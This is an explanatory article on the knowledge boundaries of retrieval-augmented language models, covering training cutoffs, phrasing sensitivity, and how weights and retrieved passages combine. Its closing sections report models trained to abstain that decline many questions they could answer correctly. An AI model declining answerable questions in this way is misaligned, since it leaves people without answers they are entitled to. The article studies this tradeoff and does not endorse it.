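# Knowledge boundaries of retrieval-augmented language models

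## How a language model answers with and without retrieval

A language model is a computer program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. Chatbots, coding assistants and many search tools use language models. The information a model can give about the world comes primarily from training, in which it processes an enormous body of text. Since about 2020, researchers have also combined language models with search. A separate component fetches documents relevant to the user's question, and the model processes them along with the question before it answers. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and the large commercial chatbots now do some version of it with the web.

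A model with search can answer questions that the same model gets wrong without it. Which questions those are depends on the documents, the search engine and the wording of the query, all of which can change while the model stays the same. This makes the limit of what a system knows, called its knowledge boundary, hard to locate. Suppose, for example, that someone asks a model in December 2026 who the prime minister of the United Kingdom is, and the model's training text ends in December 2025.

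### Answering from the weights

A model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers set during training and normally fixed in use. There are usually billions of them. In training, a program hides part of a text, has the model predict the hidden part, and slightly adjusts the weights to make the true words more probable. For most chatbots, the hidden part is always the next word. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of BERT, an early Google model, which correctly fills the gap in "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom" with "pound". That fact is mixed with everything else in the weights rather than entered as a separate record, and Guu and colleagues point out that this makes it difficult to determine what a network has stored and where. Facts that a model can produce from its weights alone are called its parametric knowledge.

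To answer a question, the model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then uses its weights to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, always picked the most probable token. Many current systems pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different tries.

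The whole procedure has a compact notation:

P(answer | question)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar for "given", so this is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, given the question. An answer is a string of tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the question and the tokens before it. If "Keir" has a probability of 0.9 as the first token and "Starmer" a probability of 0.99 once "Keir" is there, then "Keir Starmer" has 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. (These figures are invented.)

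A high value means that the answer fits what the model learned in training, but the answer may still be false. Roberts and colleagues noted that their training method did not guarantee that a model would learn any particular fact, and that their model produced realistic-looking answers even when it had not learned the relevant fact.

A language model uses its weights to answer a question but does not change them. The text of a conversation is part of the model's input and affects every later answer in that conversation, but not in others. If a user tells the model on Monday that Britain has a new prime minister, the model will not have that information in a new conversation on Tuesday. Some products do save notes from earlier conversations and add them to the input, which is a form of retrieval from a very small private collection. Changing the weights requires more training, which is expensive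 and which developers do only occasionally.

### The training cutoff

A model's training cutoff, which developers publish, is the date after which no text entered its training data. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 for that model. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, within weeks of the cutoff of the imaginary model in the example. For a later version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* has separate entries for the end of the training data and the end of "reliable" knowledge, both June 2026. The two dates can differ because people go on writing about an event for years, so the last months before a cutoff tend to be thinly covered.

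Some months usually pass between a model's training cutoff and its release, and people then use it for a year or more. Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, but its training data ended while Starmer was still in office.

Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 answers that an automatic procedure had marked wrong. They judged that 17 of the questions had no definite answer unless one knew the date or article the questioner had in mind. One question was who held the post of secretary of state for Northern Ireland. The answer key listed Karen Bradley, but the model answered James Brokenshire, her predecessor.

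The model in the running example will answer "Keir Starmer" from its weights, because Starmer had been prime minister since July 2024 and the last year and a half of its training text overwhelmingly names him as prime minister. That answer was correct when the training data ended and stayed correct for more than six months afterward.

### Retrieval, step by step

Retrieval means fetching passages from a document collection or the web and adding them to the model's input, without changing the model's weights. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) described a system whose outline is still standard.

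Before anyone asks a question, the builders of a retrieval system split its documents into passages, because whole documents are too long and cover too many topics to match against a question. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Where the cuts fall matters, because "He took office on 20 July" is of little use if the name is in the previous passage.

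The next step is indexing. A neural network, separate from the one that writes the answer, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. It produces similar vectors for a passage and the questions that passage answers. The stored vectors form the index.

A companion network turns each question into a vector, called the query, of the same length as the passage vectors. The system scores a passage by multiplying its vector and the query number by number and adding up the results. A higher total means a better match. Comparing the query with all 21 million passages would be slow, so Lewis and colleagues used an approximate method that finds the best matches, or nearly the best, without checking every passage. The system then keeps the top few passages, which was 5 or 10 in training.

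BM25, an older method than vector search, ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Lewis and colleagues tried it in place of their vector search, using the same documents. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, the share of correct answers fell from 44.0 to 31.8 percent for one version of their system. On FEVER, where the task is to check claims against Wikipedia, BM25 did slightly better than vector search, perhaps because the claims contain many names.

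Finally, the system joins the text of the passages to the question, and the model continues from there, token by token, as it would without them. The model does not have to use the passages. Guu and colleagues describe one way training can fail. If the early retrievals are unrelated to the question, the model learns to ignore the documents, and the retriever then gets no useful signal and cannot improve. The model can also still use knowledge stored in its weights after it receives a passage. The system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8 percent of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

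### The sum over passages

Guu and colleagues wrote the combination of the two parts as one equation. In words instead of their letters:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, passage) × P(passage | question)

The left side looks the same as before, but it now describes the whole system. On the right, P(passage | question) is the weight the retriever gives to one passage for this question. A standard formula computes the weights by raising e to the power of each passage's matching score and dividing each result by the total, so that the weights add up to 1. P(answer | question, passage) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer when the question and that passage are both in its input. The sign Σ means that the products of these two probabilities are added up over every passage in the collection. In practice, the system includes only the top few passages, reasonably assuming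 that nearly all the others have weights close to zero.

The prime minister question again serves as an example, with invented numbers and only two passages. A government page from November 2026 has a share of 0.7, and a news article from 2025 has a share of 0.3. The model gives "Andy Burnham" a probability of 0.9 with the government page in its input and 0.05 with the news article. The total is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645, so "Andy Burnham" is the most probable answer. If the retriever swapped the two shares, the total would fall to 0.305 and the system would probably answer "Keir Starmer", even though the model's weights and the two documents were the same.

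Guu and colleagues also added an empty passage to the ones their system retrieved, for cases where no document was necessary. Given the empty passage, the model uses only the question and its weights, so answering without retrieval is one term of the sum in the equation.

Most current systems do not compute this sum. They put all the passages into one long input and generate a single answer from P(answer | question, passage 1, passage 2, …). The network combines information from the passages and its weights internally, so how much each contributed can't be read off directly. The equation is still a good guide to where an error can come from, since a system can retrieve the wrong passage or use the right one poorly.

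### Origins

The terms and basic designs for answering with and without retrieval date from 2020. Roberts and colleagues coined "closed-book question answering" for answering without access to outside text, by analogy with an exam that students take from memory. An open-book system can look things up. The researchers tested T5, a family of Google models with up to 11 billion weights, and found that the largest models' closed-book scores were competitive with those of many open-book systems.

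REALM, by Guu and colleagues, appeared in the same month and introduced training the retriever and the language model together from the start. Training raised a passage's score for an input if the passage made the hidden words easier to predict than the average retrieved passage did. In May, Lewis and colleagues followed with RAG, which jointly tuned an existing retriever and an existing text generator. RAG scored 44.5 percent on the Natural Questions test with a generator of only 400 million weights, while T5, with 11 billion weights and no retrieval, scored 34.5 percent. These models are small and long superseded, and are now of interest for their designs.

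Models still use retrieval because knowledge stored in weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source, as *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) explains in a short history of the field. The later systems in that history include RETRO, which showed that a large enough store of documents could make up for a smaller model, and Atlas, which let its operators update its documents without changing the generator.

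### Three places to search

Retrieval experiments differ widely in what the model can search, so results from one setup may not hold in another.

The simplest source is a fixed document collection, such as the Wikipedia copy above. Researchers know exactly what is in it, can repeat a test on it, and can replace it with another collection. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked their system questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?", first with an index from one date and then with an index from the other. The system named 70 percent of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index, and 68 percent of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the wrong index for the year, accuracy was 12 percent for the 2016 leaders and 4 percent for the 2018 leaders. The model's weights were the same in every test,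 so on questions of this type, at least for a small model trained to rely on its passages, the answers depended mostly on the documents.

Live web search replaces the fixed index with a commercial search engine, whose contents and ranking change daily and outside the experimenter's control. The same model given the same question on 19 July and again on 21 July 2026 would have received different pages, and rerunning the first search today might not return the original results.

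In a search agent, the model writes its own queries, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or stop. The same weights produce the queries and the answers, so what the model has stored in them influences what it finds. An agent might search for "UK prime minister December 2026" and find the answer in one step. It might instead search for news of the Starmer government, a query based on its outdated answer, and learn from the first headline that the prime minister has changed. Or it might assign "Keir Starmer" such a high probability that it never searches and gives the closed-book answer despite having web access.

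### Two answers to one question

On 30 November 2026, the British government published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a news story from the Prime Minister's Office about the control of AI. Its headline begins "Prime Minister Andy Burnham". The model with the December 2025 cutoff was not trained on this page. Without retrieval, it answers that the prime minister is Keir Starmer. With the page in its input, it will very likely answer Andy Burnham, and it can cite the page. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so it answers Starmer again once the page is removed from its input.

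When asked to name the prime minister, the system answers incorrectly with search off and correctly with search on. A user who wants the name has good reason to rely on the result with search on, as long as the search keeps finding the right page. A developer deciding whether the model is safe to use offline needs the result with search off. It remains an open question which of the two answers shows what the system knows.

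## What a model knows without retrieval

The closed-book boundary separates the questions a model answers correctly without retrieved text or tools from those it does not. In the running example, the prime minister question crossed that boundary in July 2026, when the true answer changed. To keep such cases out of their measurements, researchers often ask about facts that stay fixed, such as the club where a band played its first gig.

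A model may answer one question about a fact correctly and a reworded version incorrectly. Asking each question and grading the answer is enough to separate the questions a model can answer from those it can't. But people who ask what a model knows usually care about facts, and drawing a boundary between known and unknown facts also requires a rule for combining the model's answers to several questions about the same fact.

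### Two definitions

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, proposed such a rule. For each fact they take a set of phrasings, which are questions with the same meaning, and a set of accepted answers, which are different names for the same thing. They also pick a threshold, written ε, which lies above 0.5 and can be as high as 1. The model passes on a phrasing if

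P(answer | phrasing) > ε

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the answer, as before. A fact is prompt-agnostic knowledge if the model passes on every phrasing ("prompt" is the usual word for the text a user gives a model). It is prompt-sensitive knowledge if the model passes on some phrasings and fails on others, and unanswerable if the model fails on all of them. Prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive facts both lie inside the knowledge boundary, so a single phrasing that works is enough to put a fact inside.

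In their experiments, Yin and colleagues counted any one accepted answer as a success, which is the sensible reading of the formula for prompt-agnostic knowledge. Taken literally, the formula requires every accepted answer to pass the threshold. But "Starmer" and "Keir Starmer" can't both have a probability above 0.5, because they begin with different tokens and the probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to 1.

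A survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), separates the phrasings that a tester has tried from all the phrasings that are possible. It defines three boundaries, each inside the next. The outward boundary encloses the facts for which the model answers every tried phrasing correctly. The parametric boundary encloses the facts for which at least one possible phrasing works, whether or not anyone has tried it. The universal boundary encloses everything that humans know and can express as a question with an answer. Together they give four types of knowledge:

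| Type | Condition | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | P > ε for every phrasing tried | Inside the outward boundary |
| Prompt-sensitive known | P > ε for at least one possible phrasing, but P < ε for at least one phrasing tried | Between the outward and parametric boundaries |
| Model-specific unknown | P < ε for every possible phrasing, though humans know the answer | Between the parametric and universal boundaries |
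| Model-agnostic unknown | No human knows the answer, so no question-and-answer pair exists | Outside all three |

Suppose a model gets a fact right with every phrasing in a test but would get it wrong with one that nobody tried. Yin and colleagues would call the fact prompt-sensitive, while under the survey's definition it is prompt-agnostic. The survey's definition is easier to apply, but a fact's type then depends partly on the test, and adding one phrasing can change it.

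### One fact in five phrasings

Oasis, a British rock band, played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Suppose that a model assigns these probabilities to "the Boardwalk" as the answer (the figures are invented):

| Phrasing | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Oasis played their first gig at a Manchester club called ..." | 0.93 |
| "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" | 0.82 |
| "At which venue did Oasis make their live debut?" | 0.74 |
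| "Which club hosted the first ever Oasis concert?" | 0.62 |
| "what venue did oasis first play" | 0.35 |

With ε at 0.6, the model passes on every phrasing except the lower-case one, so the fact is prompt-sensitive. A tester who left out that phrasing would class the fact as prompt-agnostic under the survey's definition. With ε at 0.8, the model passes only on the top two phrasings, and a tester who used only the other three would conclude that it did not know where Oasis started. With ε at 0.95, the model passes on none of the five, and the fact falls outside the boundary unless someone finds a sixth phrasing that passes.

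The weights are the same throughout. A model that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities would still complete the sentence in the top row correctly 93 times in 100. One that always picks the most probable token might get even the lower-case question right, since a probability of 0.35 is enough if every other token has a lower one. The right threshold depends on how many wrong answers the user can tolerate, not on anything in the model.

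### Testing the definitions

A correct answer with a high probability may still be a guess. Asked for the native language of a poet from Lisbon, a model whose training data never mentioned the poet will very likely answer "Portuguese" and be right. Both definitions count this as knowledge of the poet. Yes-or-no questions make guessing even easier. Yin and colleagues gave LLaMA 2, a 2023 Meta model with 7 billion weights, statements in several phrasings and asked whether they were true. The model accepted at least one phrasing for 44 percent of the true facts in one collection and 25 percent in another, but it also did so for 36 percent of the false ones in a third, so its "yes" answers were almost no evidence of knowledge.

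No test can show for certain that a fact lies outside a model's knowledge boundary, because the test would have to include every possible phrasing. Yin and colleagues built a program that searches for phrasings that draw out the correct answer. It turns the words of an ordinary question into vectors and adjusts them step by step to raise the probability of that answer. A penalty keeps the meaning close to the original, and the program converts the vectors back into words when they come near enough to real ones. With one randomly chosen phrasing per fact, LLaMA 2 got 24 percent of the facts in a collection called KAssess right. The figure rose to 50 percent when a correct answer to any of the collection's phrasings counted, and to 70 percent with the search. On another collection, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, went from 9 to 18 to 48 percent. Both models are long superseded, but for any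 model, trying more phrasings can only add to the facts inside the boundary, and there is no way to tell when the search is complete.

A search that aims at the correct answer may also produce a question that gives the answer away. To check this, the researchers ran their search on made-up facts. In one collection, where false answers replaced the true ones, LLaMA 2 gave the false answer for 3.4 percent of the facts after the search, compared with 1.3 percent using one ordinary phrasing and 3.3 percent using any of several. In a collection of made-up biological facts, the rate after the search was zero. The leak was small in these tests, but they may understate it, because a false answer has to displace a true one that the model learned, while a correct answer that is already a plausible guess may need only a slight hint.

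### Rewording in newer models

Newer models are still sensitive to wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models reworded versions of questions from four standard test sets in factual knowledge and mathematics. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, but answers to individual questions switched between right and wrong much more often, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23 percent.

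Some of that flipping could come from random token sampling. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares the effects of resampling and rewording. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness in 6.6 percent of cases when the prompt wording was the same and in 17.2 percent when it was different. Rewording had a larger effect than resampling in 11 of the 12 settings tested.

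*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It compared questions that stay close to the wording of a Wikipedia article with conversational versions of the same questions, and found no significant effect of phrasing in any of 104 statistical tests. But the tests compared the distribution of scores over all the facts, which can stay the same even if rewording changes which facts the model gets right. Overall accuracy also hardly changed in Faghih and colleagues' study. The effect of wording may well average out for a developer comparing two models on thousands of questions, but it can still change the answer a user gets to a single question.

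### Stored facts and recalled facts

The main result of Calderon and colleagues concerns the difference between the facts stored in a model's weights and the facts it can recall when asked. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it when given the text that precedes it in the article, typically about 100 words. It counts as known if the model can answer four questions about it without that text. Two are direct questions, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two are reverse questions, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The researchers sampled eight answers to each question and required more than half to be correct.

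GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models in late 2025, had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. When they had to answer immediately, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. The failures were concentrated in rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and recalled 84.6 percent of those it had encoded. For the least visited pages, the figures were 94.5 percent and 63.3 percent. Reverse questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of encoded facts when the questions followed the direction of the article and 74 percent when they reversed it. The reverse questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognize answers they failed to produce.

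The standard for counting a fact as "encoded" is lenient. The researchers chose facts that were hard to guess, but 100 words of context can still narrow the possible answers. The facts also all come from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favor as training text, so the share of encoded facts could be much lower for obscure material from other sources.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for unstated facts in the internal computations of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had a language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it had never come up. They then scored every candidate answer, paired correct answers with incorrect ones, and counted the pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. Some of the scores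 used only the model's output probabilities. The remaining score came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on different questions to predict correctness from the numbers inside the network.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. Volvo makes this bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 assigned "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Pairing each of two correct candidate answers with each of four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

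Across the three models, the probe's score was on average 40 percent higher than the best score from the output, though the gap ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. These included 9 percent of all questions where the probe still ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. The remaining 44 percent of questions had at least one correct answer in 1,000, about twice the share the models got right when they always picked the most probable token. The researchers suspect that some of these correct answers were guesses, which is a good reason to distrust any rule that accepts one success in many attempts as evidence of knowledge.

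This hidden knowledge is of limited practical use. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2 to only 23.7 percent, because the correct answer was often missing from the samples. It is also unclear how well hidden these facts are, since the study used one wording per question. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt might bring some of them out. The researchers did not test larger models because the method needs too much computation.

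### Reasoning and further training

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with reasoning turned on and off, without changing their weights. It sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted a question as answered if any was right. Reasoning helped in every comparison. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, it nearly doubled the share of questions answered, even though about 90 percent of those questions need only a single fact and so require little reasoning.

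Part of the gain came from the extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on the first try was 26.2 percent, compared with 20.6 percent without reasoning. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the results worse. The content of the reasoning also mattered. The researchers extracted the related facts the model had written, removed any statement of the answer, and gave the model the list with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit. In effect, the model was retrieving passages from its own weights, and it could invent them. Reasoning that contained a false fact was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

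Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. A closed-book score therefore means little unless it is reported with how much the model was allowed to write before answering.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and a program strengthens whatever led to correct ones, can also improve recall. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, trained two Qwen3 models on facts whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large sample of web text. They then tested the models on different facts that appeared often in that text but that the models had failed to recall in three attempts. Recall of these facts rose from 0 to 10.1 percent in the smaller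 model and to 7.05 percent in the larger one. Ordinary training on the correct answers from the same data gave less than 1 percent in both.

The researchers chose test facts that the models had just got wrong, so a few correct answers on a later attempt would be luck. The result for ordinary training suggests that luck accounts for very little. The new answers can't have come from the training facts either, because those involved different kinds of relation. So the models probably knew these facts already and became better at recalling them. Still, they got about nine in ten of the test facts wrong, and a fact's frequency in a sample of web text is only a rough sign that it was in a model's own training data.

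Prompting can narrow the gap in recall between reasoning models and models that answer directly. On questions about medical codes, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 23.7 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. When Zhang and colleagues told both models to work down through the hierarchy of codes first, the gap shrank to 7.5 points. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models did not recall facts as well as they could by default, and that reinforcement learning on factual questions can improve their recall.

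### The blurred cutoff

The closed-book boundary is blurry even in time. No text entered the training data after the cutoff, but the text from before it is a mixture of old and new. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) defined a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that best matches the model. To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity, or how badly it predicts a text, on these versions. They took the month with the lowest perplexity as the effective cutoff.

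The training data of the RedPajama models included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but their effective cutoff for Wikipedia was in 2019. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from web crawls, which pick up old copies of articles on other sites. The programs that remove duplicates miss pages that differ only slightly. The Pythia models had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of their Wikipedia copy, because the builders of their dataset had deliberately included that copy three times. All these models are old, and developers may have since changed how they prepare their data.

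Later work has found similar gaps by a different method, asking models about dated events. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), the reliable knowledge of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, ends in September 2023. The paper gives July 2024 as OpenAI's stated cutoff. The model gave September 2021 when asked for its cutoff.

Stated cutoffs can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge may extend up to a few months past the published date. It recommends using the release date as a strict upper limit, since developers rarely change the weights of a released version. The exception is newer information that an operator adds to the system prompt.

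If a minor office changed hands in autumn 2025, the hypothetical model with the December 2025 cutoff might therefore name the previous holder as the current one, yet correctly answer a question about January 2026.

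## What the model and its retriever can answer together

By the simplest estimate, a model with retrieval can answer every question that its weights or the fetched passages cover. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a retrieval system's knowledge boundary this way. The definition is practical because researchers can test the weights and the passages separately. But actual systems get many questions inside this boundary wrong and some questions outside it right.

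### Combined coverage

In symbols, the definition is:

combined coverage = closed-book boundary ∪ retrieval coverage

The sign ∪ means union, so a question is in the combined coverage if it is in at least one of the two sets. Retrieval coverage is the set of questions whose answers the fetched passages contain or imply. A passage in the collection does not count if the retriever misses it.

Sun and colleagues used a yes-or-no test for each part. For the weights, they sampled ten answers with no passages in the input and required all ten to be correct. For the passages, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judge whether the text held the answer. Applied to the 7-billion-weight LLaMA 2 and 3,610 items from Natural Questions, the two tests give four groups:

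| | Passages hold the answer | Passages do not |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows it closed-book | 204 | 40 |
| Model does not | 2,125 | 1,241 |

The model could answer 244 questions, or 6.8 percent, from its weights. The passages covered 64.5 percent, and the weights and passages together covered 65.6 percent. Only 40 questions, about 1 percent, were covered by the weights but not by the passages.

However, the test for whether the weights hold an answer is much stricter than the test for whether the passages do. A question counts as unknown even if the model gets it right nine times out of ten, but one sentence in one passage can be enough for it to count as covered. A looser threshold or a more recent model would move many questions into the top row.

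Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) use the same union and four groups in *ERA*. Their formula for retrieval coverage requires a single passage that contains the answer, which would exclude questions whose answers follow only from two passages together. In practice, they have GPT-4o judge the retrieved passages as a set, so these questions probably do count.

### Covered questions that the system gets wrong

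The effective boundary encloses the questions that the whole system answers correctly. Over three question sets, the untuned model in Sun and colleagues' tests answered only 64.1 percent of the questions in its combined coverage. It answered 49.9 percent of the questions that only the passages covered, even though it had sufficient context, the usual term for retrieved text that holds enough information to answer the question.

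Newer models have a similar gap. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a test from the wiki of the video game Minecraft. It has 700 answerable questions, each of which describes a situation in the game and asks for a fact from the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. They tested 27 models, about half of them both with and without reasoning. Average accuracy was 24.3 percent without retrieval and 68.5 percent with five retrieved passages. Yet those five included the passage with the answer for 91 percent of the questions.

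Grading may explain part of this difference. Three language models scored the answers, giving half a point for partly correct ones, and human graders agreed only moderately with one another on the same task. But the difference is more than 22 points, so the tested models probably overlooked or misused many passages.

### Answers that neither source contains

The system can also answer some questions outside its combined coverage. Suppose a user asks the model with the December 2025 cutoff which office the current British prime minister held in 2020, and the retriever fetches a page that names Andy Burnham as prime minister but doesn't mention 2020. From its weights alone, the model would answer about Keir Starmer, who became leader of the opposition that year. To answer correctly, it has to take Burnham's name from the page and recall that he was mayor of Greater Manchester in 2020.

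A question can require both sources, with the retrieved text holding part of the answer and the weights supplying the rest. *Evaluating the External and Parametric Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models* (2024) treats this as a separate case, but the table above has no cell for it. If applied strictly, the two tests would count such a question among the 1,241 that neither source covers.

Models often fail to combine a fact learned in training with one supplied in the prompt. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected facts that each model could state correctly, then wrote a new fact to pair with each. In their example, a model that can correctly state that the earth is spherical is told that "Z-man" was born on earth, then asked for the shape of the planet where Z-man was born.

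Some of the multiple-choice questions concerned invented organisms and included "unknown" as an option. Llama 3.1-70B chose "unknown" 24 percent of the time with no text and 63 percent of the time with the new fact in its input, apparently because it then relied on the text for the whole answer. The figure returned to 24 percent when the prompt described the text as insufficient and instructed the model to use its own knowledge. It fell almost to zero when the text contained both facts needed for the answer. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, chose "unknown" less often when it had the new fact. Both models date from 2024.

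A more recent test, *ImplicitHop* (2026), found that models combine facts in their input far better than facts in their weights. With facts from Wikidata, a public database, models correctly combined up to three facts from the prompt at least 94 percent of the time. They correctly combined two facts from memory 37 to 64 percent of the time, although their weights contained every fact. Fetching a second page about Burnham's career would therefore probably help, even if the model's weights already contain that information.

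A passage may also help a model recall an answer that the passage doesn't contain. Calderon and colleagues found that about 100 words of context could help models recall facts they had missed when asked directly. The system may have been able to answer some of the 1,241 questions for this reason, and others because the model could already answer them, but not reliably enough to meet the ten-out-of-ten standard.

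### Training a model to decline

To teach the model when to answer and when to decline, Sun and colleagues trained it on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred response was the correct answer if either the model's own knowledge or the retrieved text covered the question, and "I don't know" if neither did. Training took about six hours on a graphics processor.

Afterward, the model declined 65 percent of the questions that neither source covered. It answered 63.7 percent of the covered questions correctly, almost the same as before. But 38 percent of its refusals were on questions that at least one source covered.

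The researchers also trained a version without any of the uncovered questions. That version never declined to answer, and it answered 73.3 percent of the covered questions correctly, so learning to say "I don't know" lowered the model's accuracy on those questions by nearly ten points. The tradeoff was probably worthwhile for most uses. Counting correct refusals as successes, the full method scored 64.1 percent overall, and the version that never declined scored 48.2 percent.

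The researchers also tried training with only one half of the union. The model answered 49.4 percent of the covered questions when the passages alone set the boundary, and 32.6 percent when the weights alone did. The passages-only model had learned to decline whenever the passages didn't help, so it did especially badly on questions that only the weights covered. Its accuracy on those was 43.4 percent, compared with 68.9 percent for the full method.

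Shin and colleagues repeated the training on two newer models with 8 billion weights, which answered only 44 and 49 percent of covered questions and declined 48 and 60 percent of uncovered ones. The Qwen3 version declined far too often on questions about events taken from Wikipedia's pages for individual years, which were unlike the training questions. Shin and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but Thakur and colleagues found a similar trade-off in three models that other groups had trained to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly declined 89.3 percent of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7 percent for its base model, but attempted only 43.6 percent of answerable ones.

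This kind of training may also discourage correct two-step answers. For questions that neither source covers, Shin and colleagues put even the true answer among the rejected responses, to discourage lucky guesses. If the tests place the question about Burnham's job in 2020 in that group, the model learns not to work out the answer.

### What moves the boundary

The effective boundary depends on the following:

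B = f(W, Dₜ, R, q, k, b)

B is the set of questions the system answers correctly. W is the model's weights, Dₜ is the documents as they were on date t, and R is the retriever. The query's wording is q, the number of passages given to the model is k, and the budget b is how much searching, reading and reasoning the system may do. Even if W stays the same, changing any of the others can move the boundary.

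#### Documents

New documents can add answers. The Minecraft wiki did not cover copper horse armor until July 2025, so no retriever could find the armor's strength in the March copy that Thakur and colleagues used. With a copy from August, the same models could have looked it up. Replacing documents can add some answers and remove others. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their 2016 index with the one from 2018, their system could name the new officeholders but could no longer name most of the old ones.

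Adding documents can make the system lose correct answers even if every old document stays in place. Suppose the system gives the model the top five passages, and the page naming Burnham ranks fifth. If someone adds an archive of news from 2025, a single article that matches the question better will push that page to sixth place, and the model won't receive it.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured how enlarging a document collection affects retrieval and answers. They took 830 very difficult questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, and assembled a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking which documents held the evidence for each question. The researchers then added general web pages until the collection was almost a hundred times as large. For the best retriever they tested, a vector model called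 Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the share of evidence documents among the top 100 results fell from 47.7 to 37.6 percent. Some of the added pages may have held useful evidence that nobody had labeled, but the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, also fell, from 10.4 to 7.1 percent.

With BM25, the older word-matching method, the same model improved from 3.5 to 5.4 percent. BM25 gives more weight to rare words, and a larger collection probably improves its estimate of which words are rare. BM25 still did worse than the vector model on both collections.

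#### Number of passages

Giving the model more passages raises retrieval coverage, for example by including a page ranked sixth, but it can also make answers less accurate. *ReFilter* (2026) reports that as passages were added, the share of evidence retrieved kept rising, while accuracy rose only up to a point and then fell. The additional passages were increasingly irrelevant, repetitive or contradictory.

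*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) tests whether extra passages reduce accuracy because they resemble the question or because they add text. When Phi-2, a small Microsoft model from 2023, received only the passage with the answer, it got 52.5 percent of questions exactly right. With 19 more passages that resembled the question but lacked the answer, accuracy fell to 24.5 percent. Replacing 15 of the 19 with passages that matched the question poorly raised it to 30.5 percent. Similar passages were therefore more harmful than dissimilar ones, but most of the loss remained after the replacement, and the amount of text may account for much of it. Larger models may lose less accuracy.

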